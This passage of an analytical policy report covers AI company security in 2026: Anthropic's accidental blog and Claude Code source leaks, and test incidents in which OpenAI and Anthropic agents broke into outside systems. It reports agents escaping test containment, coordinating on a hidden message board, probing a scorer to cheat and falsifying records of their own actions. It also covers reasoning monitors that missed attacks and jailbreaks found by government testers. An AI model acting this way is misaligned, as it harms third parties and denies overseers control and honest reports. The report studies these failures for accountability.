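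Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It works because weights are very large. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them out, which gives the security team time to notice. Half a million lines of source code, at about 40 bytes a line, come to 20 megabytes and would take two seconds to copy at that rate. Anthropic called its version of this control preliminary and expected to tighten it over time.

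The report is mostly Anthropic's description of itself, though outsiders had checked some of it. Auditors had reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, and the company held several security certifications that required audits. Security and related roles made up 5.2% of its staff, just above the bottom of its own 5–10% target range. It was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

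Anthropic wrote in the same report that protecting weights was "only one aspect" of its security programme, which also covered cloud infrastructure, customer data and other intellectual property. Anthropic was thus claiming to protect material such as blog drafts and source code, but through this wider programme rather than under ASL-3.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, a month before the leaks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to pause if it cannot put the required protections in place before its models reach the next level. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind, which it believes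 would be bad for safety. GovAI lists one of RAND's security levels among the protections this reasoning applies to.

This argument has some merit for the most expensive defences. If several companies have equally capable models, a state that cannot steal one company's weights can try another's, so heavy spending by a single company gives the world little protection. The argument does not apply to cheap controls, such as checking what is in a software package before releasing it, which a company can do whatever its competitors do.

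In place of the old structure, Anthropic now publishes roadmaps of its safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from its models. Version 3.1, dated 2 April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. A revision later that month strengthened outside checking by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

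Anthropic also defended its record when it introduced version 3.0, saying that ASL-3 had proved feasible overall and that the policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards within months. A voluntary commitment's influence on other companies might matter more than its effect on the company that makes it, but OpenAI and Google had also signed the White House commitments that summer, so they had other reasons to write such policies.

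### Blog files open to the public

On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had left internal files where anyone could find them. They included images, PDFs and details of a private event for chief executives. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge who examined the material at Fortune's request, counted nearly 3,000 files linked to Anthropic's blog that the company had never published on its news or research pages.

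One file was a draft blog post about an unreleased model, which Anthropic called both "Claude Mythos" and "Capybara". According to Quartz, Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model outperformed Claude Opus 4.6 on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity tests. Anthropic considered the model an unprecedented cybersecurity risk, but revealed it through a basic security mistake.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that "human error" in configuring its content management system, the software it uses to publish its website, had made the draft accessible. The company closed public access to the files after the magazine contacted it. *Anthropic Security Lapse Exposes Unreleased AI Model Details*, by Morris, reports that Anthropic also said the leak did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its infrastructure.

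Anthropic did not detect the misconfiguration itself and learned of it from a journalist. In October 2024, it had published a non-binding list of future ASL-3 controls that included regular audits of its cloud systems to find and correct misconfigurations. If such an audit had also covered the website's file store, it would have had a good chance of finding thousands of publicly searchable drafts.

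### Source code in a software release

The second leak involved Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. Developers install it from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 31 March, security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed that version 2.1.88 included a source map, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Companies usually compress their code before release, which makes it hard to read. A source map links the compressed code to the original so that programmers can trace errors, but it can also let anyone who has it recover the original.

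The Hacker News (2026) reports that the leak exposed nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the version, but within hours people had copied the code to several public repositories.

The two leaks had different causes, which some press coverage confuses. The code leaked because Anthropic made a mistake in packaging the release. BeyondMachines blames a misconfigured npm registry, but the registry worked normally and distributed the package Anthropic had uploaded. Making uploaded files private by default would have prevented the leak from the blog, and an automatic check that rejects any package containing a source map would have prevented the code leak.

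A second mistake may have contributed to the code leak. TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it leaked 512,000 lines of Claude Code source code* reports, based on a description posted with one of the copies, that the source map pointed to an archive of the readable code in Anthropic's cloud storage. If so, anyone with the archive's address must have been able to open it, and proper access settings would have limited the damage from the packaging mistake.

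An earlier version of Claude Code may have exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, according to developer community analysis reported by BeyondMachines. This claim is much less certain than the 2026 leaks, which Anthropic confirmed. If the claim is true, the 2026 source leak is considerably worse, because Anthropic had 13 months to add a simple check after the first one.

### Was it only human error?

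After the code leak, an Anthropic spokesperson gave several news organisations the same statement, calling it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The spokesperson said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and that the company was introducing measures to prevent another.

The part about credentials is unusually easy to test because thousands of people have the code and could search it for passwords and keys. Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's other security claims this way.

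Whether the leak was a "security breach" depends on the definition. Nobody broke in, but Anthropic failed to keep confidential code confidential, which is part of operational security. The leak exposed the harness around the model. Botcrawl's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source in npm Package* explains that this layer determines how Claude Code uses tools and how it stores and recovers context. Attackers who can read it can look for weaknesses without guessing how it works. Competitors can also learn from it, though they cannot run Anthropic's models with it.

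"Human error" is probably an accurate explanation for both leaks, but it is a poor defence because release controls exist to catch people's mistakes. Anthropic recognised this in 2023, when it wrote that ASL-3 security should not depend heavily on people following rules by hand. By May 2025 it also reported having a secure build pipeline that verified digital signatures. A signature shows that a package came from Anthropic and hasn't been altered since, but not that it contains only what Anthropic meant to publish, so a correctly signed release could still have included the source map.

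No model weights are known to have leaked in either incident, so Anthropic may have kept its narrow promise about weights, even though its ordinary controls on publishing failed. The main ASL-3 defences protect the computers that hold the weights, but both leaks came through channels that Anthropic had built to share things with the public.

The lack of any known weight theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, since advanced attackers often go undetected for years.

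### The reports about Mythos Preview

Bloomberg reported a potentially more serious incident on 21 April, in which a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), summarising Bloomberg's report, adds that the group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

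Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm the access. It had found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The live demonstration makes the report credible, but without a published finding from the investigation, it should not be counted as a confirmed failure. If the report is right, the group used the model but is not known to have copied its weights. The weakness would be in supplier control, which Anthropic had promised since 2023 to review regularly.

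### Judging a company by its leaks

The two confirmed leaks show that a company with a strong public commitment to safety can still fail at routine security. Anthropic had a detailed policy, certifications and a large security staff, yet it published its own source code. A government deciding how far to trust a developer should not treat a good safety policy as evidence that the developer's contractors, websites and software releases are secure.

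This evidence does not justify calling Anthropic's public position insincere. Its policy is about catastrophes, and a leaked blog draft is not one. A company could reasonably assign its best security engineers to protecting its model weights and accept more risk elsewhere. The leaks would be evidence of insincerity if Anthropic had known about the weaknesses and ignored them, so it matters whether the reported February 2025 exposure happened.

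The leaks also don't show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors. A company that releases software more frequently has more chances to make a mistake. If a company's checks miss a serious packaging error once in every 1,000 releases, it has about a 26% chance of at least one leak in a year with 300 releases (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), but only about a 1% chance in a year with 12. Outsiders can also spot an accidental publication much more easily than a theft like the one at OpenAI in 2023, though a theft may do more harm.

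The effect of the policy itself is even harder to isolate, because the leaks are consistent with two plausible effects. Its focus on model weights might have drawn staff and attention away from the website and software releases, or it might equally have improved security in general. Anthropic says that to limit the flow of data out of its secure systems, it had to learn how data leaves the company, which also helped it detect and respond to threats.

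The measures Anthropic promised after the code leak offer a more useful test, because Claude Code packages are public. Anyone can download each new version and see whether it includes a source map. Researchers could use the earlier versions that are still available to compare the number of mistakes per release before and after March 2026, and do the same for other companies' coding tools.

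## AI agents that attacked outside systems during tests in 2026

Anthropic's leaks in March 2026 came from staff mistakes. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed a different kind of failure, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. All three had signed the 2023 White House commitments, so their conduct can be checked against what those commitments required.

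### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know who was behind it or which model the attacker had used.

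The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found previously unknown flaws in supporting software and got around several controls.

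According to OpenAI's 26 August technical report, the agents got online on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

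OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

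The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack. After breaking into Hugging Face, agents attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator access. They could read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what they had done, or Hugging Face might have told it, since Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its own systems.

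### The warnings before July

OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board on a shared server, where agents left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test could continue.

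The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. When responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could do with it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back online the next day. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not grasp how important the message board was, even though another team had seen it in May.

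OpenAI's monitoring had therefore partly worked, but nobody put the findings together or stopped the tests. This makes a detection rate harder to define, because a company can record an alert, investigate it and still not understand what happened.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them in much of its training and internal coding work, but not in these tests. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the monitor because OpenAI had since improved it using what it learned from this incident. Incidents that weren't used to improve the monitor would test it better.

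### What outsiders could check

On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, published a joint report alongside OpenAI's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

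In July, OpenAI thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to look for test answers, but the joint report corrected this explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents could generate the answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

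Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a problem for any company that relies on such transcripts to investigate incidents.

In its own report, OpenAI said its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Some of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for getting around obstacles in ways it had not intended.

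The outside review had a narrow scope. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. They also did not assess OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

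The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. This admission is useful because any evaluator who needs a company's permission to return faces the same pressure.

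Outsiders have checked much of what the agents did, but the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how its staff responded and whether its new controls work. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to look for root causes in a model's training and judge whether the developer's fixes address them, which could take weeks or months.

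### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

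All three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, a contractor that builds cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to defeat any controls to reach the internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

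The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic itself missed the earliest incident, from April, for about three months. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review two days later. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in that none of the victims had complained.

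In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same contractor. Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR's investigation, which had not yet begun. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

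Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When its researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped by luck in the original incident.

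Much less is known about Meta's case. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

In the table below, time to detection runs from the first known break-in to the day the company identified its own model as the cause. Time to disclosure runs from that day to the company's first public statement.

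| Company | Relevant promise in force | Event | Who detected it | Time to detection | Time to disclosure | Independent review | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | White House commitments of 2023 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its agents | 9 days | 1 day | METR and Redwood, on the agents' behaviour only | Paused some training; extended monitoring to tests |
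| Anthropic | White House commitments; its own safety goals | Three break-ins, the earliest in April 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Up to about 3 months | 6 days | Agreed with METR | Paused tests and some training; set rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic | As above, for the White House commitments | A fourth break-in, January 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing for METR's review | About 7 months | Weeks | Agreed with METR | Searched far more transcripts |
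| Meta | White House commitments | Models hacked real systems during tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Whether anyone broke a promise

OpenAI does not seem to have clearly broken any of its White House commitments in the Hugging Face breach. It was testing its models for dangerous abilities, as it had promised, and nobody is known to have stolen model weights. The commitments did not specifically require a company to contain an agent during a test, warn outsiders who might be at risk, or act on an alert within a set time.

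Testing may even have increased the risk. To find out what a model can do, a company weakens its safeguards and gives it hard security problems. Commitments that encourage such tests therefore also encourage companies to create agents that could do serious damage if they escaped the test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably run these tests anyway, because they need to know what their models can do before selling them, but a commitment to test is incomplete unless the company also commits to containing the test.

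Anthropic's case is less clear. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets separate goals for security and alignment. The security goal is to prevent theft, sabotage or manipulation of Anthropic's models, so it doesn't cover a model attacking somebody else. The alignment goal is to ensure that models do not cause harm on their own. Claude's behaviour fell short of the alignment goal, but Anthropic presents that goal as something to work towards rather than a standard it had already met.

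Anthropic's promised supplier reviews left another gap, because they were meant to protect its own model weights and code. A reviewer with that purpose might approve a contractor that kept Anthropic's secrets safe without checking whether its test machines were connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that its security work had not covered tests well, especially those run by outsiders, but writes that its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic still failed to control its contractors, which is part of operational security.

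Meta had made the same White House commitments, but without details of its tests it is impossible to judge whether it broke one.

If a company can keep its voluntary commitments while its agents break into 41 servers, those commitments do not cover an important part of security. The 2026 accord directly addresses containment, but the companies signed it two months after the Hugging Face breach. State governments may hold OpenAI to account in other ways. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

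The incidents also show a weakness in companies' accounts of their own compliance. Anthropic last updated its public summary of how it meets its voluntary commitments on 23 July, the day it began to review its test runs. Even an honest summary could not have covered incidents that Anthropic was only starting to find.

### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It then began a two-week pause on some training of models intended for release. By late August, it had moved staff to security and safety work and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal tests, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the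 second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause.

The companies lost time to these pauses, which makes the pauses more convincing than another statement of principles. But the companies clearly paused in response to the incidents. If the 2023 commitments had improved containment, we should have seen better-guarded tests or quicker action on the warnings before July.

Anthropic had already made one large change in April, when it started a company-wide security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The incidents cannot have prompted this effort, because Anthropic did not find any of them until July. Anthropic attributes the effort to its models' growing abilities and its heavier use of agents, so it is not good evidence for the effect of a commitment either. The effort reduced standing access to model weights and blocked outbound traffic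 from Anthropic's computing clusters by default, but it did not cover Irregular's test machines.

Some of the new rules address the failures directly. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitors that read the model's reasoning during all training and tests that involve tools. If a severe alert goes off and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

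Anthropic requires outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. They must also state which systems are in scope and monitor runs as they happen. Checking the internet connection would probably have been enough to prevent all four of Anthropic's incidents.

Nearly all the evidence on how well the new defences work comes from the companies. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how well this result carries over to real systems. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. But a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude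 that nothing was real. OpenAI's monitors also read models' reasoning, so they might make the same kind of mistake.

OpenAI's restrictions on internet access failed again within a month of the company publishing its plan. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had announced a much wider pause on training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI acted far more decisively than it had in June.

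### Evaluators inside the companies

The pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI made in mid-September to host permanent outside evaluators could fill some of the gaps in the August review. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit by Wijk and colleagues. It invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out that their data were incomplete. They did not learn until that last visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was usually the name of an agent that was directing much of the work.

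An evaluator who had been at OpenAI since May might have heard about the message board when staff first saw it, and might have asked why the tests were still running. That would have required OpenAI to share its internal incident reports and let the evaluator raise the alarm. An evaluator who saw only finished models would have missed this incident, because it began during training and involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

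METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than its work at OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended if both sides agree, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. But this is a temporary investigation of known failures, and a permanent evaluator would need similar access before a failure occurred.

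The 2026 accord calls for external auditors, who may visit only occasionally to check whether controls exist. This is a narrower job than that of an evaluator who watches tests as they happen. Either one has a reason to avoid embarrassing a company that can dismiss them at will.

### High scores and long lists of incidents

OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%) received the two highest scores when Wang and colleagues rated companies on the 2023 commitments. Meta scored 66.7%. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed the most about agents attacking outside systems. Anthropic has reported four incidents in its own tests, and UK AISI reported another involving Claude in August. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was much larger than any of these, so which company has the worse record depends on whether incidents are judged by number or severity.

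One explanation is that a company with no better controls could have a clean record because it runs fewer tests. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs. At that rate, a company that performed 1,000 similar runs would have about a 2% chance of at least one incident (1 − (1 − 3/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰). This estimate is rough because runs in the same misconfigured environment are not independent and Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts.

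Candour could produce the same pattern. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and two of the victims did not know that anyone had broken in. A company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. OpenAI's disclosure in 2026 is weaker evidence of candour, even though it took one day and OpenAI had kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. Hugging Face had already announced the 2026 attack and found a trace of OpenAI in its records, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret.

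It is also possible that the promises were ineffective. OpenAI did not use its good monitors in the tests where it most needed them, and Anthropic, despite its long safety policy, did not verify that a contractor's machines were offline. Wang and colleagues' scores would not have revealed either failure, because they are based on companies' own documents and mostly concern matters other than containment. Even a deserved high score may therefore be weak evidence of good containment.

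All three explanations could be true at once, and these cases are not enough to distinguish between them. With only three companies, the incidents would fall in the same order as the scores by chance one time in six. All three companies had also signed the same commitments, so there is no company here that had not signed to compare them with. Anthropic's four incidents are closer to one observation than to four, since they all happened in environments built by the same contractor, with the same mistake about internet access.

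Researchers could compare containment at the companies more fairly by staging escapes at each one without warning its security staff, then recording how many escapes the staff caught and how long it took to catch them. They would not have to wait for another real attack.

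## Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

Staff at CAISI and UK AISI already attack frontier developers' models under voluntary agreements, and both institutes have found serious flaws that the companies then fixed. Those flaws were in the companies' products. Whether the partnerships also make the companies themselves more secure depends on what officials are allowed to see.

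### How a testing partnership works

A company first gives the institute access to a model, often before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently reduce or remove the safeguards on models they give CAISI, so that it can test their full abilities. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

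Some tests measure what the model can do, such as how well it hacks a simulated network, and the results may affect how the company releases it. In other tests, officials try to defeat the model's safeguards or take control of the product built around it. Unlike the first kind of test, a successful attack reveals a flaw the company can fix.

The officials report privately to the company, which decides what to do. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, and its description mentions no power for officials to order a repair or delay a release. If the company makes a change, the testers may attack the new version so someone outside the company checks the repair.

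### The American agreements

The first US agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST said at the time that its institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

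On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST does not report how many evaluations found a flaw, how many flaws the companies fixed or how long the fixes took, so the number of evaluations is weak evidence of how much the testing helped.

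Trump started a second arrangement a month later. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

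In May, NIST had called CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. Trump's order instead put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of the framework. The order gives NIST's director a consulting role but does not mention CAISI.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not release the document or say when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

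Most of what the public knows about the framework's terms comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One of her sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

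Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A review limited to finished or nearly finished models would probably have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them. Hiding the rules is harder to justify. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute instead worries that officials are building an arbitrary licensing system in secret. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim while the rules are private, nor can they tell whether a company has submitted a model that it should have.

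### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

The best evidence that testing partnerships help comes from two accounts published on the same day in September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have exploited them to take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

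CAISI at first thought these flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Its staff then bypassed those protections with a method that worked about half the time. They reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This is a good result for the partnership, because OpenAI had missed the flaws in its own testing before it released the product. Finding them also took knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI, which not every outside tester would have.

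OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. Users were exposed from the product's release until the repair, but OpenAI does not give the date of the repair. If CAISI had reported the flaws two weeks after release, for example, users would have been exposed for about 15 days. A partnership can shorten this period by finding flaws sooner and by getting them fixed faster, but OpenAI published a figure only for the repair time.

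UK AISI instead tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, its staff met with OpenAI's about once a week. They submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some of these led OpenAI to change its products, its policy enforcement or its classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous content. OpenAI says it assessed all the reports, but it does not say that it fixed every weakness.

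UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the work, its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests. With bans on, an ordinary attacker who set off that many alerts would probably lose access before succeeding.

This is useful evidence about how hard the safeguards were to defeat, although it lacks a baseline. Testers could make it more precise by recording how many hours of expert work each universal jailbreak took, which OpenAI's account does not include. A rise from 5 hours to 50, for example, would be much more informative than the word "substantially".

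Anthropic's own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes tests of the company's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The two institutes found several kinds of weakness, both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to resist similar attacks, which is a more lasting repair than blocking a single exploit. When the account was published, Anthropic was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its defences. It did not report how long the repairs took.

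Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. The institutes support these accounts, which makes them better evidence than most corporate statements about security. NIST credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies, and UK AISI assessed OpenAI's safeguards after repeated rounds of attack and repair. But the institutes had an interest in showing the same thing, because successful repairs help to justify their budgets. An independent researcher could settle much of this with a dated list of all the flaws that showed how serious each one was and when the company fixed it.

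### What officials do not inspect

These tests improved the security of AI products. The ChatGPT Agent flaws put users' accounts at risk, and the classifiers stop customers from misusing a model. Neither result shows whether a thief could copy OpenAI's weights or whether Anthropic checks its contractors.

No public description of the US or British agreements mentions a right for officials to check where a company stores its model weights, which staff can access them, how it supervises contractors or what its incident logs contain. The agreements may include terms that the announcements omit. But if officials had made such checks, the two companies would probably have said so in their long articles about how government partners had improved their security.

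Trump's executive order does not fill the gap. One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but its security measures are mainly for government systems and critical infrastructure. It mentions "insider-risk" protection when describing the access that developers may give the government, but this seems to mean that officials must protect a developer's model while they have it. It does not require the developer to guard against its own insiders.

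The unpublished framework reportedly goes further by calling for models to stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, during the review of up to 30 days. Citing Axios, Nolan adds that employees "would be limited from accessing models". If companies follow these rules, they would be the first known terms in a US testing arrangement that directly affect how a developer guards a model. But they would apply only during the review, so a thief could wait until it ended. It is also unclear who would check the logs.

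In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for containing highly capable AI agents, aimed at anyone who trains or tests them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) The agencies recommend that companies allow agents to reach only approved network addresses, attack their own controls before relying on them, and hire independent auditors. They also recommend that companies share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISI and the NSA.

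National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed it to take and that compromises the operator's controls. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, which seems to fit the definition of a control incident, or at least of a near-miss. If the practices had existed and OpenAI had followed them, CAISI and the NSA might have heard about the agents about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff would have had to recognise what they had seen, which they largely failed to do.

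| Part of operational security | What officials are publicly known to do |
|---|---|
| Storage of weights and staff access | No known inspections; the US framework reportedly sets rules for the review period |
| Contractors and suppliers | Nothing known |
| Containment of agents | US agencies publish voluntary guidance |
| Incident detection and logs | US agencies accept voluntary reports from companies |

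### UK AISI's tests of July 2026

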